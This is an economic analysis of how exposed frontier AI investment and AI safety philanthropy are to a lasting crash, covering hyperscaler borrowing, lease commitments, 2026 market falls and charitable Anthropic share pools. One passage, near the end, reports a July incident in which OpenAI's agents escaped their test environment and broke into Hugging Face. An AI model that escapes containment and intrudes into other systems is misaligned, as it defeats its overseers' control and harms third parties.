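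| Case | Compared with the old peak | Compared with the earlier trend | Compared with the pre-boom level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom capital investment, mid-2000s | Below | Unknown | Unknown | Noam |
| Clean energy venture capital, 2013 | At least 60% below 2008 | No steady trend | About equal to 2006 after inflation, well above 2005 | Gaddy and colleagues |
| Energy venture capital, 2025 | More than three times 2008 after inflation | No steady trend | Far above 2006 | Oliver Wyman, IEA |
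| Electric vehicles' share of venture deals, about 2021 | About equal to the peak of 2006–2009 | Unknown | Above | Van den Heuvel and Popp |
| Other clean energy's share of venture deals, 2016–2020 | About 60% below 2008 | Unknown | Roughly equal to 2005 | Van den Heuvel and Popp |
| Public energy research as a share of GDP, 2025 | About half the 1980s peak | Unknown | Unknown | IEA |
| R&D at American companies with debt due in 2008, one year later | Unknown | About 8% below similar companies per standard deviation of exposure | Unknown | Mezzanotti and Simcoe |
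| American productivity, 2015 | Unknown | About 6% lower because of the slump | Unknown | Massari and Shadmani |

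## How vulnerable is frontier AI investment to a lasting fall?

The companies that cut research most in 2008 had debts coming due when new loans were scarce. The largest investors in AI were fairly safe from this while their existing businesses earned enough to pay for their data centres. In 2026 their spending outgrew those earnings. They now borrow heavily, as do the smaller companies that build for them, so a loss of confidence among lenders could stop projects that customers still want.

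### From profits to debt

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the five largest American cloud computing companies, increased their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

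The research group Epoch AI found that this spending was growing by about 70 percent a year, while operating cash flow was growing by only about 23 percent. On those trends, Oracle's spending had already exceeded its operating cash flow, Amazon's was about to, and Microsoft's would in 2028. The European Central Bank (ECB) found less cash to spare. Its November review of financial stability found that free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, had turned negative this year at most US hyperscalers, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Either spending sped up after Epoch AI calculated its trends, or the two organizations count spending differently.

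Amazon and Oracle have both spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $26.0 billion and it spent $44.2 billion on capital projects, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Oracle's free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites Oracle's filings.

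Bonds fill much of this gap. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds on October 30, 2025, and Oracle sold $30 billion in February 2026, according to IESE Insight. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, which is safer than borrowing. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) calculates that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023. Such debt now makes up about 31 percent of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

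Borrowing also makes AI investment more sensitive to interest rates. Outside funding costs a company more than its own cash, as Menzie Chinn illustrates in Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending*. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.19 percent on January 2 to 5.29 percent on September 30, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. A developer that borrowed the whole sum would owe about $450 million more in interest each year if its rate rose by the same 1.1 percentage points.

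### Promises that companies don't record as debt

Hyperscalers also pay for data centres in ways that keep the borrowing off their balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler and a group of investors set up a separate company to build the data centre. The investors put in some of the money and the company borrows the rest. The hyperscaler usually keeps a minority stake and signs a long lease or a contract to buy computing capacity, and lenders rely on those payments.

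The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of the venture behind Meta's $27 billion Hyperion campus in Louisiana, so the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, a company doesn't record a lease until the building goes into use. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion of commitments outside the balance sheets of eight companies. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies.

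These totals add up payments due over many years at face value, so they aren't comparable with ordinary debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's figure from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Leases that had not yet started made up $1.14 trillion, contracts with suppliers $1.93 trillion, and guarantees for other companies $115 billion, or about 4 percent. The low share of guarantees is only partly reassuring, because a company pays on a guarantee only if another company fails, but it generally owes its own rent and take-or-pay payments even if its customers never come.

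In Dixit's model, such lease commitments would raise the cost of leaving the market. They should therefore keep spending up early in a slump, because a hyperscaler that abandoned a data centre would still owe rent on it. If the slump lasted, the rent would use up money the company needed to start building again. In the ECB's downside case, earnings disappoint, then the hidden debt gradually appears on balance sheets and worsens credit ratings.

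Suppliers finance their customers too. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in companies that buy its chips and has backed their data centre loans. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI is due to be a tenant, and it would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or defaulted. According to *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers pledge as security for loans. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this "circular financing" makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

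Supplier finance could plausibly create the kind of feedback that lets a market settle at either a high or a low level of investment. While sales are strong, Nvidia can afford to support its customers, who then buy more chips. In a bust, its guarantees would come due just as orders fell and used chips lost value. No one has estimated whether this feedback is strong enough to keep investment low after other conditions recover.

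### How well do Minsky's categories fit?

Minsky classified borrowers by whether their income covers the payments due on their debts. Spending on a new data centre isn't such a payment, so a company with negative free cash flow can still be a hedge borrower, the safest of his three kinds. Amazon, for example, could probably repay its lenders if it stopped building, because its long-term debt of $119.1 billion is less than five quarters of operating cash flow at its early 2026 rate.

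The classification below is a judgment from these accounts and from how each kind of company earns its money.

| Borrower | Closest kind | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | Hedge | They have promised large payments that don't yet count as debt |
| Oracle | Speculative | It is profitable and could shrink its plans |
| Ventures such as Hyperion | Hedge while the tenant pays | Losing one tenant could turn them into Ponzi borrowers |
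| CoreWeave and others that rent out AI chips | Speculative or Ponzi | Lenders look at future contracts as well as present income |
| AI developers that run at a loss | Ponzi | Much of their money comes from shares, not loans |

Oracle is the weakest of the five hyperscalers. FactSet (2026) reports that the rating agency S&P has cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade. According to *The AI Bubble*, by the economist Dean Baker (2026), Oracle's bonds already have junk-level yields, and the company, unlike the other four, has no hugely profitable older business to support its data centres.

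The categories also leave out how much these borrowers depend on one another. FactSet notes that hyperscalers rely on a few large customers, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. If an AI developer could no longer raise money, it would stop paying for computing power, and its cloud provider would lose income it had counted on when it signed its own leases. A hedge borrower whose customers are Ponzi borrowers is therefore less safe than it appears from its own accounts.

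### The market falls of 2026

Share prices in AI and technology fell sharply several times in 2026. On June 5 the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost 4.18 percent, and larger falls followed. vedanjanam's *Financed Like Utilities* notes that strong employment figures had pushed up long-term interest rates on June 5. That day's fall may therefore have had little to do with AI itself.

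| Period | Fall | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July | Nasdaq 10 percent below its June peak on July 29 | Technology shares had rebounded by August 11 |
| November 5 | Nasdaq down 5.5 percent, S&P 500 down 4.4 percent | S&P 500 close to its earlier level by November 11 |
| Week to November 20 | Nasdaq down 10 percent, its worst week since 2020 | A rally in AI shares began late the next week and continued on December 2 |

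In July, investors worried that capital spending was growing faster than earnings (*Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*, 2026). AI stocks fell on November 5, after American midterm elections in which opponents of data centres did well. They partly rebounded the next day (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). By November 11 the broader S&P 500 had nearly recovered, and CoreWeave rose 24.7 percent that day (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*).

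Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value in the week to November 20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal, Anthropic's first days on the stock market were testing what investors would pay for AI companies, and the Fed was still raising interest rates. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. AI shares had begun to climb again by the end of that week, and Digital Journal's *Tech firms extend rally as AI trade picks up pace* (2026) reports further gains on December 2.

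Shares of weaker borrowers had generally fallen more. By Baker's count on November 23, Oracle's shares had lost 48.1 percent since the start of the year and CoreWeave's 44.8 percent. Microsoft and Amazon each lost about 7.5 percent in the week to November 20. Minsky's theory would predict this pattern, but Nvidia had lost 32.7 percent since January despite having ample income.

There is much less evidence that spending plans changed. In the August analysis of the July fall, the research firm TrendForce expected nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $886.7 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 90 percent more than in 2025. It expected their capital spending to reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027. These forecasts predate the November falls, so they can't show whether those falls changed spending plans. After November 5 the American data centre industry's association said it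 remained committed to expansion, but didn't say whether any company was delaying projects.

The clearest change in policy came from Nvidia, which said it would be "disciplined and selective" in financing the infrastructure its customers need. This affects the weakest borrowers most. Croucher, writing on November 23, mentions no hyperscaler that had cut its plans, but two weeks is a short time for such a decision, since large companies usually revise their spending forecasts when they publish quarterly results.

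### What could make a fall last?

Debt makes a long slump more likely because, as in Keen's model, the loans remain after the income disappears. But unlike the companies in that model, a failed data centre owner can default and sell its buildings to a buyer who doesn't take on its debts.

The chips would be worth much less to that buyer. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a campus drawing 200 megawatts costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion pays for chips and other computing equipment. If that equipment is useful for five years and the owner buys none during a five-year slump, the buildings and power supply would remain, but restarting the campus would cost about two-thirds of the original price. The telecom bust left more that was still usable, because fibre lasts longer than chips.

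Companies may also build too much. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of American data centre investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be larger relative to the economy than the railway, electrification or telecommunications booms. The ECB warns that a boom financed by debt could end in overbuilding even if AI does transform the economy. Investment might then stay low for years, even without hysteresis, because existing data centres were enough. Chips have short lives, however, so a surplus of computing power would shrink within a few years if nobody replaced them, which would limit the fall.

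Local opposition to data centres could last longer than a surplus. Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 and supported restrictions in all but one. In Texas, which has an estimated 27 percent of planned American capacity, the governor-elect campaigned on an immediate halt to new approvals. If such rules exempt existing data centres, they make it harder to enter the market than to stay in it. Companies would then need higher expected profits to rebuild after a bust than they needed to build originally, unless they could move to places that still allowed construction.

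### What would bring the money back?

When Nvidia's shares fell in November, its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion. The earnings of the companies that buy its chips are better evidence of lasting demand, because Nvidia's revenue is largely other companies' capital spending, some of which Nvidia helped to finance. The ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations, although much of their income comes from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping.

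Those older businesses could fund a recovery in AI investment. All five companies in Epoch AI's analysis were profitable, and FactSet judged that the hyperscalers other than Oracle could take on substantially more debt before a rating cut. The ECB describes their balance sheets as strong, but cautions that agencies may have based their ratings on growth that won't happen. If AI investment collapsed, these companies could probably resume investing sooner than CoreWeave or an unprofitable developer, since they would have less need to persuade lenders. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted by Croucher, expects slower spending to make the boom last longer.

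Lenders may be more patient than in earlier busts. Slok (2026), in a paper for an ECB forum, argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds supply much more of the money this time. They can wait decades for repayment, whereas banks rely on deposits that can be withdrawn overnight. But the Fed found high-yield bond funds and private debt vehicles among the holders of the riskier loans, and it estimates that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centres and related businesses. Patient lenders would reduce the danger of a sudden panic, but they could still refuse to finance new data centres after losing money on earlier ones.

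Governments have their own reasons to sustain AI investment. President Trump responded to the November 5 fall by saying he was "100% in favor" of the technology. David Eiswert, a fund manager at T. Rowe Price, argues that governments may maintain or increase their investment because AI is important to productivity and national security. Such support would resemble the temporary subsidy in the worked example of two stable states, which revived the market only if it was large enough.

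Capable models and data centres would also still exist if their owners failed. A buyer could run an existing model without paying to train it again, just as the investors who bought Iridium out of bankruptcy got satellites that were already in orbit. Research could meanwhile make AI cheaper to develop, so investment could recover to a lower dollar level than before without any loss of capability.

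### Is there a bubble?

Baker thinks there is a bubble and that it began to deflate in November. He uses the term to mean that irrational investors are putting money in the wrong places, much as a central planner might fund obsolete factories. He regrets the losses to pension savers but argues that "the sooner the bubble bursts, the better", because the damage grows as the bubble does. He had expected hyperscalers to escape serious harm because cancelling their large data centre plans would probably be good for them, but he admits that Alphabet's 10.3 percent fall in a week undermines this. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group, also says the stock market "looks bubbly", but finds the danger from fragile financing harder to assess.

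Dan Ives, a technology analyst and one of AI's best-known supporters on Wall Street, called the sell-off in the week to November 20 "panic driven". He thought investors were discounting a fourth industrial revolution just as it was about to take off. He had earlier compared the November 5 fall to those of March 2020 and April 2025, which both proved good times to buy. His comparison leaves out the telecom bust of 2000, from which many companies never recovered.

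Wachter and Wachter (2026) make a more formal argument for optimism in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, inferring from the scale of investment that companies expect an AI boom. This assumes that companies invest to maximise their value, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Companies could also be wrong to expect a boom. In January, the BIS judged the risks to the financial system moderate in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), but noted that share prices had run far ahead of pricing in debt markets, so shareholders and lenders also disagreed.

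If Baker is right that there is a bubble, expected profits were too high and investment should settle at a lower level, whereas if Ives is right that there isn't, investment should keep growing. In both cases investment would be following expected profits, so neither outcome would be hysteresis.

The events of 2026 can't show whether companies would start building data centres again if expected profits collapsed and then recovered. Share prices fell, but in July and early November they largely recovered within weeks, and companies continued with their planned construction. The November 20 fall might have led to cuts if it had continued, but AI shares were rising again before the hyperscalers next published quarterly results. So no one has seen how much conditions must worsen before these companies stop building, or how much they must then improve before building resumes.

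## How closely does safety funding follow the value of AI companies?

Most of the money that donors gave to AI safety in 2026 came from a fortune made at Facebook, well before the AI boom. A crash in AI shares would therefore threaten safety funding less directly than it would threaten data centre construction. But the largest gifts that safety organisations now hope for would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so funding could soon follow the value of AI companies much more closely.

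### Who pays for safety work?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest donor. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that invests and makes grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The table's last column is a judgment about how each source would respond.

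| Source | Size | Origin of the money | Likely response to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion expected in 2026 | Mostly the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Slower growth or cuts, but little risk of a sudden stop |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million in the first half of 2026 | Many donors, with no public breakdown | Depends on what each donor owns |
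| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 across all causes; no public figure for safety | Its stake in OpenAI | Large loss of wealth, smaller effect on this year's grants |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026, including other causes | Its own investments, with no public breakdown | Depends on its AI holdings |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million expected in 2026 | Tallinn's technology wealth | Depends on one person's wealth and choices |
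| Government institutes | No combined figure public | Taxes | Slow, and mostly political |
| Safety teams inside AI companies | No comparable figures public | Revenue and investors' money | Cuts if the company needs to save cash |

If Longview keeps up its pace, these donors will give about $1.5 billion in 2026, not counting the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient accounts for roughly two-thirds of that. The total is approximate because it includes Macroscopic's giving to other causes and counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

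The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion also pays for work such as disease research. Even its "AI resilience" programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so it isn't clear how much of the money would count as safety funding. The $1 billion figure comes from TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

Share prices don't set the budgets of government institutes, although a long slump could reduce tax revenue and make AI look less urgent to ministers. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that these institutes have had a hard time keeping staff.

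The companies themselves could afford to keep their safety teams for some time. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to burn $45 billion this year, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. At that rate the money would last nearly three years. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion before fees when it went public in November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and a later fall in its share price wouldn't reduce that cash. But a company under pressure might not choose to spend its cash on safety, since the companies that Mezzanotti and Simcoe studied cut research first.

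### Coefficient's rapid growth

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

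From $1 billion, commitments would have to fall by about 83 percent to reach their 2024 level of $168 million, or by 65 percent to reach their 2025 level. Halving them would be a disaster for many grantees but would still leave the total almost three times as high as in 2024. AI investment was already booming in 2024, so commitments would probably have to fall even further to reach their level in an earlier year.

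A cut in commitments also takes time to reach grantees. If Coefficient paid half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next, it would pay out about $676 million in 2026. If new commitments then dropped back to $168 million in 2027 and stayed there, it would still pay out $584 million in 2027, 14 percent less than in 2026, and $168 million in 2028. Some actual grants are longer than this. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to deceive their developers.

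Although the growth coincided with the AI boom, Coefficient attributes it more to its staff's expectations than to rising share prices. They now think that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, partly because of the "unprecedented revenue growth" of AI companies. They also expect new donors and want safety organisations to be large enough to use the money well. A bust could weaken either reason even if Moskovitz and Tuna lost no money. Disappointing revenue would be evidence that transformative AI is further away, and fewer new donors would mean less reason to expand in advance. However, Coefficient says most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer.

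Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that continued fast progress in AI increasingly looked to him like the default, but he added in a footnote that extrapolating this way can drive bubbles. The same optimism may be raising both AI investment and safety funding, in which case both could fall without one decline causing the other.

His letter also gives a reason not to predict Coefficient's budget from its donors' wealth. In March he wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would focus on starting organisations that could grow later. But by the autumn, commitments were on course to nearly triple.

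Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, so roughly four-fifths came from one couple. If much of their fortune is still in Meta shares, it would shrink in an AI bust, because Meta is one of the companies spending most on data centres. They were also early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they had moved that stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

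### Gifts that depend on Anthropic's share price

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of Anthropic shares intended for charity. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares of their own, and the company matches these pledges at up to three to one. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their personal holdings.

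The fund, staff pledges and matches were together worth about $144 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. Each $1 change in the share price changes that total by roughly $1.6 billion. Forlini reports that by December 4 the shares were 45 percent above their $83 offer price, or about $120. The table applies that price to the same holdings.

| Pool | Approximate shares | Value at $87.64 | Value at $120 |
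|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $74 billion | $102 billion |
| Staff pledges | 242 million | $21 billion | $29 billion |
| Company matches | 558 million | $49 billion | $67 billion |
| Total | 1.65 billion | $144 billion | $198 billion |
| Founders' pledges (separate) | 1.35 billion | $118 billion | $162 billion |

Only the fund's share count comes from a company filing. The others are press estimates of the pledges' value, divided by the share price used in each estimate.

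The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom. They also have to wait longest to sell. Some of their shares are locked up for up to a year after the November 18 prospectus, though others may be released after about six months. Most other holders are locked up for up to 180 days, until May 2027 at the latest. Once employees can give their shares, many may put them in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but don't require yearly payouts.

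Anthropic has not published a timetable for payments from the Public Benefit Fund. When it announced the plan in October, it had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). It has since promised more details.

Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as Canelakes reports, the next addition becomes possible at about $124.50 a share. On December 4 the price reached $124.08, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

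If the price passed $124.50, the board added the shares, and the price then fell back to $83, the fund would hold about 1.19 billion shares worth $98 billion, instead of 847 million worth $70 billion. Unless the board could take the extra shares back, the temporary peak would leave charities permanently better off. This would be hysteresis caused by a donation rule rather than by sunk costs.

### How much would go to safety?

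Nobody knows how much of their money Anthropic's employees will give to AI safety. They have many interests, and global health and animal welfare organisations also hope for donations. The company's own giving so far offers little guidance. It has committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That gift is the closest of the four to safety funding, but it is political spending rather than research funding.

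Small changes in the share of donations that goes to safety would greatly change safety funding. If donors gave away 10 percent of their $198 billion each year, each 1 percent of those donations that went to safety would provide about $198 million a year, more than Coefficient committed in 2024. A 5 percent share would provide nearly $1 billion a year, roughly as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

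The 10 percent rate is also a guess. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, used it in a widely read estimate of future giving. In May she valued the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, which would yield $37 billion a year. She said this could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Doubling valuations alone would bring it to $74 billion, so to reach $100 billion donors would also have to give about 13.5 percent of their assets a year. If valuations halved, giving would fall to about $18 billion a year at the 10 percent rate, and further if worried donors also slowed down.

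Giving from past fortunes suggests that 10 percent is ambitious. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by AsiaOne, said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expected AI donors to give faster, because many believe the next few years will be extremely dangerous. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become, because its potential donors at Anthropic will each decide for themselves.

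### Money already in use and money only expected

Between November 23 and December 4, the value of the three main Anthropic pools rose by about $54 billion, more than fifty times what Coefficient expects to commit to safety this year. Safety groups could not use that increase to hire anyone, because most of the shares were still locked up and the fund had announced no grants. A fall of the same size would not have changed current budgets either.

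Suppose Anthropic's shares fell 80 percent in January 2027, from $120 to $24. The three charitable pools would shrink from $198 billion to about $40 billion. Safety organisations would still have their existing grants, so this $158 billion loss alone would not take funding below its 2024 or 2026 level. Even the remaining $40 billion could provide about $200 million a year for safety at a 10 percent payout and a 5 percent safety share, though donors who had lost most of their wealth might well revise both percentages.

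Expected donations can still affect current budgets. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with its new three-year grant, and Coefficient is encouraging other organisations to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power. New donors can help pay for these larger organisations if they arrive before the grants end. Otherwise, existing donors will have to cover the whole cost or let the organisations shrink, and some could lose staff.

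A crash in 2029 could therefore do more harm than one in January 2027, even if share prices fell by the same amount. By 2029, employees could have been donating shares for two years, and research groups might depend on those donations to pay salaries.

AI companies also don't always lose value together. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 8.1 percent and CoreWeave's fell 12 percent on December 4, partly because of news that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation becomes poorer while Anthropic's donors become richer. According to Forlini, OpenAI has lowered the valuation it is seeking in its latest funding round and still can't easily fill the round. Safety funding is somewhat protected against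 one company's failure, but much less against a general loss of confidence in AI.

### A crash under two payout rules

The effect of a crash on grants also depends on how a donor decides what to spend. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, all in AI shares, and initially budgets $1 billion a year for safety. AI shares fall just before the first year's grants, stay down for three years, and return to their old price before the fourth year's grants. The shares pay no dividends, and the foundation receives no new donations.

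Under the percentage rule, the foundation spends 10 percent of its current assets each year. Under the fixed-sum rule, it spends $1 billion a year until its money runs out. The table shows the foundation's yearly grants and its assets just before the fourth year's grants, in billions of dollars.

| Rule | Fall in shares | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Assets before year 4 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
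| Percentage | None | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| Percentage | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| Percentage | 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| Fixed sum | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| Fixed sum | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Fixed sum | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the percentage rule, the foundation sells a tenth of its remaining shares every year, so after three years it has 72.9 percent of them left whether or not the price crashes. Its grants therefore recover completely when the price does, but grantees would first have to survive three years of very low funding. After the 80 percent fall, grants drop to $162 million in the third year, close to what Coefficient committed in 2024.

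A fixed sum protects grantees for longer, but the foundation has to sell more shares while they are cheap. When the price has halved, paying out $1 billion a year uses up a fifth of the original shares annually. The foundation then has 40 percent of its shares left in year 4 instead of 70 percent, enough for four more years of grants instead of seven. After the 80 percent fall, it has sold everything by the end of year 2 and can't benefit from the later recovery in share prices, so this foundation does show hysteresis.

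Holding cash would solve this problem. If the foundation had kept $3 billion in cash and $7 billion in shares, it could have paid three years of grants without selling any shares. Even after the 80 percent fall, it would have entered year 4 with $7 billion, the same as if there had been no crash. But the cash would not have gained from any further rise in AI shares, and it would have run out if the slump had lasted longer than three years.

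A foundation with much larger assets would barely need the cash. If it held $50 billion in AI shares and made the same $1 billion of grants each year, an 80 percent fall would leave it with $10 billion, and three years of grants would reduce that to $7 billion. When the price recovered, the remaining shares would be worth $35 billion, enough for another 35 years of grants.

Actual donors rarely follow either rule exactly. Ransohoff's model uses a fixed percentage, while the OpenAI Foundation's plan to spend at least $1 billion this year is closer to a fixed sum. Coefficient says it cares more about the quality of its grants than about giving away a set amount. Someone with a donor-advised fund can stop giving during a crash, which keeps the shares for later but leaves grantees without that money in the meantime.

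### Does scrutiny of AI now depend on AI valuations?

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It cites the investigation of a July security breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, which relies on donations and had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. TNW warns that if AI shares fall, money for such investigations will shrink just as the need for them grows.

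The example only weakly supports the first part of that warning. TNW itself points out that Coefficient's money comes overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune, so the grant that supported Redwood didn't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI going public. The warning applies better to the next wave of donations, which would come largely from shares in those two companies.

The older fortunes are also partly tied to AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Macroscopic took part under its former name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Moskovitz was an early investor too, which brings the number of safety funders who invested early in Anthropic to at least three. Any stakes they still hold would lose value in the same crash as Anthropic employees' shares. A research group with grants from all three might therefore have less protection than it appears to.

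It is less certain that a bust would increase the need for scrutiny. A company short of cash might test its models less carefully, which would make outside investigators more valuable. It might also train fewer new models, which would give investigators less to do and make a cut in safety funding less harmful. But existing models would remain in use, and someone would still have to investigate their failures.

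The best reply to TNW is that donors can partly control how closely their grants follow share prices. They can spend little compared with what they own, keep reserves, or promise money for several years. But a long commitment is only as reliable as the assets behind it, as grantees discovered in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A three-year promise gives a grantee much less security if the donor keeps everything in one company's shares than if the donor sets the money aside.

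### Should donors sell their Anthropic shares?

People who plan AI safety giving disagree about what Anthropic's shareholders should do when the lock-ups end. Some argue for selling most of the shares as soon as possible. They think shareholders could earn more from other investments, mainly a range of AI shares bought with borrowed money. They also point out that safety donors as a group own too much of one company. If Anthropic does badly, the field will be short of money, and an extra dollar will achieve more than it would if Anthropic did very well and these donors had plenty.

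Concentrating wealth in one company can reduce the good a donor should expect to do, even if the shares gain value on average. Suppose Anthropic's shares are equally likely to triple or fall by 80 percent, and each doubling of a donor's money does the same amount of additional good. The shares gain 60 percent on average. But tripling is about 1.6 doublings, while falling by 80 percent is about 2.3 halvings, so a donor who holds only these shares should expect to do less good than one who holds only cash. On these assumptions, the best split is 37.5 percent in shares and the rest in cash.

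Selling AI shares to buy other AI shares with borrowed money would not protect a donor against a general AI bust. If the donor borrows a dollar for every dollar of their own, a 50 percent fall wipes out their whole investment, leaving nothing to benefit from a recovery. This might be a good bet for someone confident that AI companies will keep growing, but someone worried about a lasting drop in safety funding should want assets that hold their value during an AI bust.

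Holding on to Anthropic shares has paid off so far. Employees could sell some of theirs in April 2026, but many kept them, so buyers got fewer than they wanted. The company was valued at $965 billion in a funding round in May and about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November. But one success is weak evidence about single shares in general. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor, studied about 26,000 American shares since 1926 and found that most earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills.

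Other objections to a quick sale are stronger. If the founders sold most of their shares, other investors might lose confidence in the company, and the founders might lose control of it. Heavy selling could also lower the share price for other shareholders, including employees who plan to donate their shares. Selling gradually would reduce this problem but keep donors exposed to a bust for longer.

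Money might also be less useful in a crash than the argument for selling implies. If AI shares fell because the technology had stalled, dangerous systems would probably be further away and safety work less urgent. But if debt or too many data centres caused the fall while the technology kept improving, the work would remain just as urgent and donors with cash would be especially valuable. Donors can't know in advance which kind of crash will happen.

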